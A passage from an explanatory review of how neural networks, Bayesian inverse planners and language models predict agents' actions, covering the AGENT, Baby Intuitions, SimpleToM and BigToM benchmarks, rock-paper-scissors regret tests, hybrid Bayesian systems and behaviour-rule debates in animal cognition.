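The score also depends on how researchers combine the errors from different moments of a video. Suppose one video has nineteen errors of 0.1 and one of 2, while another has twenty errors of 0.2. The first has the lower average (0.195 against 0.2), but its largest error is ten times as large. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error because alternatives such as the average consistently gave their networks lower scores. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) applies a localised version of the method to video world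 models, networks that predict how a scene will develop.

### AGENT and its four scenarios

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made 8,400 short 3D animations in which a sphere, cone or cube moves around obstacles to reach an object. They based each of the four scenarios on an experiment with infants:

- *Goal preferences.* The agent always goes to the same one of two objects. The surprising ending shows it going to the other one.
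- *Action efficiency.* The agent gets past an obstacle by an efficient route. At test, the obstacle is gone, smaller, out of the way or has an opening in it. In most surprising endings, the agent still takes the old route. In one type of trial, it moves straight through a wall.
- *Unobserved constraints.* The agent takes a curved path behind a screen. The screen then falls, and the surprising ending shows nothing behind it that would justify the detour.
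- *Cost-reward trade-offs.* The agent overcomes a medium obstacle to reach one object but only an easy one to reach the other. At test, both objects are present, and the surprising ending shows it choosing the one it had worked less hard for.

None of the scenarios involves a false belief. Shu and colleagues regard the abilities they test as building blocks for understanding false beliefs later.

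They compared two observers. BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, combines inverse planning with a physics simulator and works as follows:

1. It takes the position, size and colour of everything in the scene and builds a rough copy in the simulator, with cubes for obstacles and spheres for the agent and objects.
2. It considers many hypotheses about the physics, such as the strength of gravity and friction, and about the agent, namely the reward it gets from each object and how much it dislikes effort.
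3. For each hypothesis, a planner finds a path with a high reward and a low cost.
4. It weights each hypothesis by exp(−β*D*), where *D* is the distance between the planned path and the one in the familiarisation video, and β is 0.2. A path that is 10 units further off therefore gets about a seventh of the weight.
5. Its surprise at a test video is the average distance between the planned paths and the path the agent takes, using the weights from the familiarisation videos.

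ToMnet-G is a version of ToMnet whose input is a graph with a node for each agent, object and obstacle. It forms an embedding of the agent from the familiarisation videos, then predicts the agent's path. Its surprise score is the distance between the predicted path and the actual one. It was trained on 1,920 trials, all with expected endings.

To check that people are surprised by the endings meant to be surprising, Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate how surprising they found videos from a quarter of the test trials, on a scale from 0 to 100. In every pair, the average rating was higher for the surprising video than for the expected one. A single person would order about 91% of pairs correctly.

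The researchers then trained the observers in three ways: on everything, on a scenario with one type of trial left out, and on three of the four scenarios. In the last two cases, they tested the observers on the material left out of training.

| Observer | Left out of training | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
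| Single person | – | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| BIPaCK | Nothing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ToMnet-G | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| BIPaCK | One type | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ToMnet-G | One type | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| BIPaCK | One scenario | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ToMnet-G | One scenario | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

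When nothing was left out, ToMnet-G did almost as well overall as a single person, but its average of 0.84 for goal preferences is misleading. It scored 1.00 on two types of trial, and 0.57 and 0.67 on the other two. In the two types with perfect scores, the less preferred object was always harder to reach at test, so an observer could get the right answer by predicting that the agent would avoid the harder obstacle. In the other two types, both objects were equally hard to reach, so the observer had to know which one the agent preferred. Across all types of trial, BIPaCK's accuracy correlated with people's (0.55), whereas ToMnet-G's hardly did (0.06).

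ToMnet-G's worst result was on trials in which an agent moves through a wall, and its accuracy on them depended heavily on its training examples. When it trained on the action-efficiency scenario without these trials, its accuracy on them was 0.05, meaning it nearly always rated passing through the wall as less surprising than taking a possible route. In the rest of that scenario, the agent usually has a more direct route at test than before, so the network had probably learned to predict straighter paths. Its accuracy on the wall trials was 0.85 when it trained on the other three scenarios instead, and 1.00 when it trained on everything.

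BIPaCK's main weakness was that it learned from the training videos how much effort different movements take, although it did not have to learn that walls are solid. In trials with a smaller obstacle, it sometimes predicted that the agent would walk round a wall that the agent jumped over. Its accuracy on these trials was 0.85 when it was trained on all scenarios and 0.75 when this scenario was left out of training.

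### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues' benchmark has simpler pictures than AGENT but demands more generalisation. The videos show plain shapes moving around a grid from above, with eight familiarisation trials before each test. There are five tasks:

- *Preference.* An agent keeps going to the same object in roughly the same place. The two objects then swap places. The observer should expect the agent to follow the object, not return to the place.
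- *Multi-agent.* It should be more surprising for this agent to go to the other object than for a new agent to do so.
- *Inaccessible goal.* It should be more surprising for the agent to go to the other object if it could still reach its favourite than if walls surround the favourite.
- *Efficient action.* A needlessly long path should be surprising, unless the agent has moved inefficiently from the beginning.
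- *Instrumental action.* An agent has been fetching a key to remove a barrier around an object. It should be surprising if it fetches the key when there is no barrier or the barrier is not in the way.

The 28,000 training episodes contain the elements of these tasks but not the tasks themselves. In some episodes, an agent crosses the grid to a single object, and in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. To pass the preference task, an observer must combine what it learned about navigation from the first kind of episode with what it learned about preferences from the second.

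Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next movement, one by processing the familiarisation steps separately and the other by processing them in sequence. The third predicted the next frame of the video. Hein and Diepold later tried a video transformer in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) introduced IRENE in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. Its input is a graph of the objects and their spatial relations instead of a picture. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each network ordered correctly.

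| Task | IRENE | Video transformer | Next frame | Steps in sequence | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.5 | 80.8 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Multi-agent | 74.9 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.8 | 85.5 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Efficient: familiar long path | 98.1 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Efficient: long path of equal duration | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
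| Efficient: irrational agent | 85.7 | 34.1 | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 78.4 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 52.4 | 91.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| Instrumental: barrier sometimes blocking | 83.5 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

The three early networks were good at finding short paths but did not learn what individual agents were like. In the preference task, the two that read the steps in sequence predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third, which processed each step separately, scored only 26.3% because it expected the agent to return to where it had gone before. All three had learned their training tasks well, including the training task that involved preferences. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the two sequential networks had trouble with the longer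 paths in the test because the objects in training were next to the agent.

Simple rules also explain some of the high scores. An observer that always predicts a direct move to the object does well in the instrumental task when there is no barrier, but not when the agent sometimes needs the key. The video transformer was much better at preferences but did worse than chance on irrational agents. Hein and Diepold found that it tended to exploit shortcuts.

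Bortoletto and colleagues interpret IRENE's results as a sign that it relies less on such rules and can attach preferences to particular agents. The multi-agent score is weak evidence for this, because IRENE was at chance on preferences, and an observer that cannot identify an agent's preference cannot attach it to that agent. Another version of IRENE, which received only the directions between adjacent things, gives more reason for doubt. It scored 98.2% on the multi-agent task and 99.7% on irrational agents, but only 31.7% when an agent took a familiar long path, because it usually rated the efficient path as more surprising. It therefore can't have passed the irrational-agent test by understanding efficiency.

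Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on different combinations of the training tasks. When they left out the episodes with keys and barriers, its average score on the instrumental task rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. The network had not learned what barriers do, so it predicted a direct move to the object, which is correct in two of the three versions of the task. An observer's average score can therefore rise because it has learned less. Leaving out these episodes also lowered IRENE's score on inaccessible goals from 85.8% to 77.7%.

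### How infants do on the same tasks

Gandhi and colleagues took the benchmark's correct answers from earlier infant experiments, each of which used different displays. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested infants on the benchmark's videos. In the main experiment, 58 infants aged about eleven months watched at home over Zoom, and 32 completed all six tasks (the researchers counted efficient and inefficient agents as separate tasks).

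The infants looked significantly longer at the surprising ending in only two of the six tasks. They expected an agent to follow its object to a new place (*p* = 0.049) and an efficient agent to keep taking efficient paths (*p* = 0.008), as they had in a smaller first experiment. They may still have the expectations tested in the other four tasks. In the multi-agent task, for example, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, and its novelty may have held their attention. In the instrumental task, the key was a tool they had never used or seen used elsewhere.

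Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants, unlike the three early networks, expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in a new environment. The evidence for this expectation is thin, because infants' looking times for inefficient agents showed no significant effect (*p* = 0.119), and the conclusion relies partly on finding no detectable difference between these results and those for efficient agents.

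The researchers compared the infants with the networks by putting looking times and prediction errors on a common scale and calculating the root-mean-square difference over the six tasks. The difference was between 0.297 and 0.492 for the three networks. A hypothetical observer that found both endings equally surprising in every task would have scored 0.143, closer to the infants than any of the networks. One reason is that the infants' average preferences for one ending over the other were small, so a network that makes strong predictions scores worse even when they are right. For instance, the networks predicted efficient paths more strongly than the infants did.

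A model can therefore score perfectly on the benchmark without performing like an eleven-month-old. Bortoletto and colleagues report that IRENE's predictions generally match infants' expectations on inaccessible goals, efficient agents, inefficient agents and instrumental actions. But in three of these four tasks, the infants showed no reliable expectation that a network could match.

### A Bayesian solution

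Gandhi and colleagues thought it would be difficult to apply inverse planning to their benchmark, because a video does not identify the agents and objects in it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2022) applied it a year later in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, by reading the positions of everything from the data files that accompany the videos. Their observer was nearly perfect on most of the tasks.

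The Bayesian observer is hierarchical because it has priors over what agents are like and learns from the familiarisation trials what each agent wants and how efficient it is. A simplified calculation shows how this helps with two of the tasks. Suppose the observer has a Dirichlet prior with α = 0.1, under which most agents strongly prefer one of two objects. If an agent has chosen the same object eight times, the probability of it choosing the other next is 0.1 / 8.2 ≈ 0.012, which gives a surprise of 4.4. For a new agent, the probability is 0.5 and the surprise is 0.7. The observer therefore passes the multi-agent task without a special rule for new agents.

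Efficiency works in a similar way. Suppose half of all agents are careful and take a wasteful path 2% of the time, and the other half are erratic and take one 50% of the time. After eight efficient paths, the agent is almost certainly careful, and a wasteful path has a probability of 0.022 and a surprise of 3.8. After eight wasteful paths, the agent is almost certainly erratic, and another wasteful path has a surprise of only 0.7. The early networks with sequences were also given eight trials but made little or no use of them to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

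Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Bayesian observer because it makes strong assumptions and does not measure surprise by prediction error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers to turn the results of the Bayesian inference into plausibility scores. They trained them on artificial data similar to the benchmark's test, whereas the networks were trained on episodes that left out the test's tasks.

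### Built-in structure and training data

The Bayesian observers had advantages in both benchmarks, but not always the same ones. Gandhi and colleagues' networks had to recognise agents and walls from pixels, so perception errors may partly explain their low scores. That explanation does not apply to IRENE, which builds its graphs from the same kind of data files that the hierarchical observer used, or to ToMnet-G, because for the results above Shu and colleagues gave both of their observers the true positions of everything.

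Unlike BIPaCK, ToMnet-G had no planner, no physics simulator and no assumption that agents move to reach objects. BIPaCK's planner and simulator only approximated the process that produced the videos. Shu and colleagues animated the agents with hand-written rules in one simulator, while BIPaCK planned in another, using simplified shapes and physical settings that it had to infer. BIPaCK's success with scenarios left out of training is therefore good evidence that a roughly correct planner helps an observer generalise from little data.

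The comparison between ToMnet-G and BIPaCK is weaker evidence that observers need a built-in planner. ToMnet-G trained on 1,920 trials, very few compared with the original ToMnet's 32 million encounters, even though each trial contains whole videos. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on their data alone will not work, and suggest more training on other physical scenes as one remedy. The large changes in ToMnet-G's accuracy on walls also suggest that the choice of training examples matters a great deal. Researchers could even generate those examples with BIPaCK's planner, and the network would then learn an amortised version of the planner, including its assumptions.

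These scores also date from 2021 to 2024 and come from small networks, so they do not show what learned observers can do in 2026. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT too, but could not reproduce the original methods because Shu and colleagues had not released the code. They knew of no other paper that had used the benchmark, so the main direct comparison of the two approaches rests on a single study.

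Another limitation is that the expected ending in most benchmark tasks has an agent pursuing its favourite object efficiently, which is also what an inverse planner assumes. A high score shows that this assumption leads to the intended answers, and in AGENT also to the answers people give. It doesn't show that the observer would predict real people well, since they often plan badly or act out of habit. To compare how well the two approaches predict real people, researchers would need recordings of people and a score for predicting what they did next.

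Some researchers have tried to keep the Bayesian calculation but write less of the model by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes a Bayesian model for each problem and adjusts it automatically before using it to infer mental states. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates hypotheses about what an agent might prefer and how it would then act, and inverse planning is used to choose between them based on the agent's actions. But the Bayesian calculation cannot recover the true preference if the language model leaves it out.

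## Testing language models by asking what an agent will do

A researcher can test a language model by describing a scene in a few sentences and asking what the person in it will do next. This works because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it about people. It doesn't need the millions of encounters with agents that ToMnet needs before it can predict a new one, and nobody has to write down the possible goals and actions, as they do for an inverse planner.

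In the grid experiments, the researchers set exactly how far each agent could see, but in a story the observer has to work out what a person can see from common knowledge, for instance that nobody can see into a sealed can. Most tests offer a choice of written answers, and the score is the proportion of correct choices. Because the person in the story is fictional, there is no recorded action to compare the prediction with, and the correct answer is whatever the people who wrote or checked the story expect the person to do. A high score therefore shows agreement with human judgment, as it did with the food-truck animations.

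### Three questions about a can of crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote a set of two-sentence stories to compare what language models infer about a person's mind with what they predict she will do. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

- *Belief.* Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
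- *Action.* Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- *Judgment.* Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The answer to the second question depends on the answer to the first, and the answer to the third depends on both. An observer that predicts from the actual state of the world will say that Mary will report the mould, much as three-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so nothing in the text prompts the reader to consider Mary's beliefs.

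Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation, such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws and belongings in closed bags. They kept the 1,147 stories that passed every check by three human annotators. They then asked 21 language models the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of these models.

| Model | Belief | Action | Judgment |
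|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All the models except GPT-5 are from 2024 or January 2025, so their scores are out of date. But GPT-5, from August 2025, shows the same pattern. It almost always answered that Mary would not know about the mould, yet in over a third of the stories it predicted that the person would act as if she knew.

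Guessing would give 50% in every column, so random errors cannot explain GPT-4o's 15.3% for judgment. It consistently called purchases like Mary's unreasonable, as they would be if the buyer had known. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of this question on three models, and none scored above 30%. People who answered the questions for a sample of 50 stories were much more consistent across the three question types.

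The high scores for belief are weaker evidence than they look. The main character in every story is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored only 62.1%. This suggests that the smaller model scored higher because it tended to answer "no", not because it better understood what people can see. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the character knows the facts, because a model could answer these correctly from the facts alone. But such stories would have shown whether a model had a default answer.

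### What a reminder changes

Gu and colleagues also tested whether extra instructions would help. The table shows the results for two of the models, again in percent.

| Help given | GPT-4o: action | GPT-4o: judgment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: action | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Told to think step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Shown its own answer about the belief | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
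| Told to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Both of the last two | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

A general prompt to reason helped much less than an instruction to consider what people are aware of. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning mentioned the snake and the neighbour's concern for safety, but not whether he could see into the toolbox. The model predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control.

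The models could therefore predict correctly when the prompt told them what to think about, but in ordinary use nobody would tell them. Gu and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has read that a restaurant's burgers are contaminated with a growth hormone. If it assumes that its user, a professional athlete, has the same information, it will predict that he will refuse the burger, and so will not warn him.

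*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examines whether models lack the ability to predict an action from a belief or have it but fail to use it. The researchers tested three fairly small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 99.4% on SimpleToM's belief questions and 28.9% on its action questions. Reminding the model of the belief raised its action score to 63.2%. The score rose to 69.7% when the researchers also trained the model briefly on one answered question from a related story just before each test question.

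This partly supports the second explanation. Saxena and colleagues point out that a model may learn something from the help, so an improvement does not show that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. The help could also have side effects. Putting the answered question in the prompt instead of training on it raised Llama's action score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

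### Pairs of stories with and without a false belief

An earlier benchmark, BigToM, does include characters who know the facts. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They built it from a template with a slot for each cause of an action: what the character wants, perceives and believes, an event that changes the world, and whether she notices the event. GPT-4 filled in 200 copies of the template, and the researchers combined the sentences from each copy in 25 ways to make 5,000 test items.

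In one example, Noor is a barista who wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A co-worker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version of the story Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not. Three kinds of question follow from the template:

- *Forward belief.* Given what Noor saw, which milk does she think is in the pitcher?
- *Forward action.* Given what she saw and what she wants, what will she do?
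- *Backward belief.* Given what she did, what does she believe?

Answering the forward-action question requires the same two steps as BToM's forecast. The observer must infer the agent's belief from what the agent perceives, then predict the agent's action from that belief and the agent's desire. The question doesn't ask about the belief, so the observer must infer it without being prompted.

Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for a false-belief story only if the model also got the matching true-belief story right. A model that missed the swap would predict in both stories that Noor uses the milk in the pitcher, which is right if she has not seen the swap but wrong if she has. A model that treated everyone as ignorant would fail in the same way, so BigToM's scores do not have the weakness of SimpleToM's belief column.

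GPT-4 got both versions right in 97% of pairs for forward belief, 79% for forward action and 40% for backward belief when it was given no example and no statement of what Noor first believed. The other 2023 models predicted actions well when the belief was true, but most had trouble when it was false. People also found backward inference difficult, answering 82% correctly for true beliefs and 72% for false ones. A person's action often leaves it unclear whether she noticed the event.

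Giving GPT-4 one worked example raised its forward-action score from 79% to 98%. The example was a question about belief rather than action, so it may have helped in the same way as the reminder in SimpleToM, by indicating that beliefs matter. Gandhi and colleagues are more cautious about the near-perfect scores from examples that also spell out the reasoning, because a model can get most items right by copying its pattern.

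The difference between GPT-4's belief and action scores was 18 percentage points on BigToM and 34 on SimpleToM. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different versions of GPT-4, but the difference is probably smaller on BigToM because its stories state whether the character notices the event. Gu and colleagues object that a model can then rely on the words "notices" and "does not notice" without working out what the character can see. SimpleToM is closer to everyday life in this respect, though BigToM has better controls.

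### Familiar stories and transparent bags

Many books and articles retell the Sally-Anne story, so the answer may be in a language model's training data. Researchers call this *leakage*. To prevent it, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

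A model can't have memorized a newly written story, but it may still have learned the general pattern of false-belief stories. In one common type, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories, such as making the bag transparent. The person could then see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate.

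Gandhi and colleagues reply that this is a mistake about transparent objects rather than about minds. When they added a sentence saying that the character can see through the bag, GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. *Understanding Large Language Models* also notes that a language model has never seen a transparent bag. This is a fair account of which step went wrong, and it suggests a remedy. But predicting what somebody will do requires working out what she can see, so an observer that fails at this step will predict her actions wrongly, however well it reasons from what she sees to what she believes.

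Small changes to a story are most useful when they reverse the right answer. If Mary's crisps came in a clear bag with the mould in plain view, she would probably not buy them, and a model that always predicted the action of an unaware person would be wrong. SimpleToM doesn't pair stories in this way. Its stories have also been online since 2024, and BigToM's since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. A high score could then reflect memory, though a low score would still be informative. BigToM has the advantage that researchers can fill its template with new stories. When Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 do this, GPT-4 scored about the same as it had on the stories it wrote itself.

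### Predicting an opponent and playing against one

In all these tests, the observer only answers questions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this leaves out the main use of theory of mind, which is to decide what to do oneself. They define *literal* theory of mind as the ability to predict others' behaviour, and *functional* theory of mind as the ability to adapt to it. They score literal theory of mind by prediction errors and functional theory of mind by regret:

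regret = Σ (*r**_t − *r*_t)

Here *r*_t is the player's reward in round *t*, and *r**_t is what the best response to this opponent would have earned.

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player that always chooses paper averages 1 and a player that chooses at random averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. The researchers asked each language model to play and, in a separate prompt, to predict the opponent's move. They then calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had always acted on its predictions.

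| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent's move correctly in 92% of rounds but played hardly better than at random. Poor prediction does not fully explain poor play, because Llama-3 70B, a newer model, still had a regret of 0.24 when the researchers told it what the opponent was about to do. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted the opponent's move correctly in only 64% of rounds. However, it played badly, with a regret of 0.91, against an opponent whose moves depended on previous rounds.

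So a good score on one ability does not guarantee a good score on the other. Neither ability requires beliefs or desires. The simple learning program, which only tracks which moves followed which and what they earned, had among the lowest regrets in the table. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence because they define theory of mind by what a system can do, not by how it does it.

SimpleToM's action question counts as literal theory of mind under their definition because it requires a prediction. *DialToM* (2026) calls such questions "functional", so that label can refer to quite different tests, and a model could pass one and fail the other.

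### Results for newer models

GPT-5, the newest model with published SimpleToM scores, still had a wide gap between identifying what an agent believes and predicting what it will do. No scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models seem to have been published by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether the strongest current models have closed the gap.

More reasoning has not reliably closed the gap. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, predicted 84.1% of SimpleToM's actions correctly, but its successor o1 predicted only 58.8%, or 60.2% when set to reason for longer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not consistently outperform other models on theory-of-mind tasks, and that more reasoning effort lowered the scores of o3 and o4-mini. Model size may help more than reasoning. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing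 over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Sean Trott and others of 41 open models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge.

The evidence of progress is stronger for adapting to opponents. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and several older models between August and October 2025. Players faced a program in a version of rock-paper-scissors, and the program reasoned at one of three levels. At the highest level, it took into account what the player would expect it to do. GPT-5 earned more than human players at every level, and its results improved as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse.

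In their second game, some models earned more without predicting better than chance. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer, again a program, chooses whether to inspect. Under ordinary instructions, DeepSeek's chat model shirked in almost every round. The researchers then asked it to predict the employer's choice first and based its move on that prediction. Its average payoff rose from 0.36 to 0.50, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this method, although its predictions were worse than chance. Much of the gain must therefore have come from no longer repeating the same move. GPT-4.1 did predict better than chance, and its payoff rose from 0.37 to 0.56, about the same as people's 0.55. GPT-5 earned 0.53 under ordinary instructions.

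These games have two or three moves and clear payoffs. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) used a less structured task, in which 16 models that process both images and text had to coordinate through nonverbal signals, with 200 trials each. Instructing the models to reason about each other to a given depth did not reliably change what they did. Most did not send signals that pointed consistently in one direction, and when such signals were present, their partners failed to act on them.

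### Letting Bayes' rule connect beliefs to actions

If a language model often fails to connect beliefs to actions by itself, a program can prompt it to do so. Hybrid systems do this by having the language model estimate how likely an action would be for someone with a given goal and belief. They then combine these estimates using Bayes' rule, as in ordinary inverse planning.

*MMToM-QA* (2024) introduced one such system, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), and a benchmark that uses both video and text. In the benchmark, a person searches for something in an apartment, and each question offers two hypotheses about what the person wants and where they think it is. BIP-ALM first turns the video and text into a single symbolic record of the rooms, objects and actions. A language model then estimates how probable each recorded action is under each hypothesis from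 the question.

Suppose a woman walks past the fridge to a cabinet. If the language model gives this action a probability of 0.6 for someone who wants wine and thinks it is in the cabinet, and 0.1 for someone who wants an apple and thinks it is in the fridge, the odds shift by a factor of six towards the first hypothesis.

The benchmark thus reverses SimpleToM's question, since the actions are the evidence and the answer is a mental state. Predicting actions is still an essential step, but the score does not measure it directly. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BIP-ALM, using GPT-J and Llama 2, both modest language models even then, outperformed other systems on this benchmark. It also notes that the benchmark covers only searches for household objects and that BIP-ALM needs a list of possible answers.

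Later systems removed some of these restrictions. BIP-ALM relies on hand-designed symbols and a language model trained to use them. LIMP, a system introduced in *MuMA-ToM* (2024), describes everything in ordinary language instead. It also handles scenes with several people and can account for what one person believes about another's goal. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to use much larger language models, with up to 405 billion parameters, without training them for the task. A smaller model trained for the task guides the larger one's estimates, and the results improved with the larger model's size.

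*AutoToM* also has the program choose the Bayesian model. A question about Mary's next action may require her beliefs, her desires and what she saw a moment ago, while another question may require only a goal. The program proposes a set of variables and relevant moments, then has a language model suggest possible values for each variable, so nobody has to list the hypotheses in advance. It runs the inference, uses the result to revise the variables and moments, and repeats the process, aiming for a confident answer.

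### A robot that tries out each possible goal

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, gave this kind of inference to a robot that builds with a person. The two take turns placing nine coloured pieces on a small grid. Each has a picture of what the finished structure should look like from their own side, and cannot see the other's picture. The robot therefore has to infer the person's picture from the pieces they place and what they say. It does so as follows:

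1. It starts with four candidate pictures and gives each a probability of 0.25.
2. For each candidate, a language model lists moves that a person with that picture would plausibly make.
3. The language model compares each list with the moves the person has made, and rates how well they fit.
4. The robot multiplies each candidate's probability by its rating and scales the results to add up to 1.
5. A language model uses these probabilities to choose an intermediate goal and then a move.
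6. An ordinary program checks that the move is physically possible, for instance that the piece has something to rest on. If the move fails the check, the program gives the reason and the language model tries again.

Suppose the ratings after the person's first moves are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The probability of the first picture rises from 0.25 to 0.55. If the next moves get ratings of 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, it rises to 0.82. The robot never has to find the best plan for each picture, which is the part of ordinary inverse planning that takes the most computation. However, the ratings come from a language model and are not measured probabilities. Mangalindan and colleagues also describe the comparison as covering all the person's past moves. If the robot multiplies a rating of all those moves by its previous estimate, it counts the early moves more than once and becomes confident too quickly.

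Five graduate students built with the robot under three conditions. The task took an average of 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 with a version that did not estimate the person's picture, and all five students finished with both. The third condition used a network trained by reinforcement learning. Only one student finished with it, and the other four gave up in frustration. In simulation, two such networks playing together had succeeded every time, in five steps, but their training had prepared them to work only with each other.

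The students' average trust score was 84.9 after working with the full system, 81.1 after the version without the estimate and 57.1 after the network. With five participants, the difference between the first two scores is weak evidence that inferring the person's goal helped. The probability of the right picture rose on average after each update, but there were only two updates per task. Scoring the lists of expected moves against the person's next move would have tested the robot's predictions more directly, but the researchers do not report such a score.

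*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of what real people did next, using recordings of Amazon shopping sessions. The system reconstructs what was on the page at each click, because a choice is hard to interpret without knowing the alternatives. A language model then suggests beliefs that would explain the click and combines them into a written profile of the shopper, without explicit probabilities. In four tests, including predicting the next action, these profiles matched or outperformed profiles based on interviews and surveys with the same shoppers. However, a profile drawn from earlier clicks has a natural advantage in predicting later ones, because it can capture a shopper's habits even if the beliefs it lists are false.

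## Whether correct prediction requires representing mental states

An observer that notices a shopper always buys the cheapest brand can predict her next purchase without any idea of what she believes. Psychologists who study animals and infants have long argued over whether correct prediction is evidence of representing mental states. A chimpanzee that correctly anticipates what another will do may be thinking about the other's mind, or it may have learned which situations lead to which actions. A regularity that links situations to actions without reference to mental states is called a *behaviour rule*.

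### A behaviour rule for every belief

Povinelli and Vonk's *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) discusses an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello in which a low-ranking and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room. An experimenter put food into one of two cups, then gave the low-ranking chimpanzee a head start. The low-ranking chimpanzee often went for the food when it alone had watched the hiding, and less often when the dominant had watched too. It seems to have understood that seeing leads to knowing, but it may only have learned to leave food alone when a dominant has been facing it. Replacing the dominant that watched with one that did not doesn't settle the matter, because the same rule covers this case: a dominant that was present and facing the food will go for it, and one that was not probably won't.

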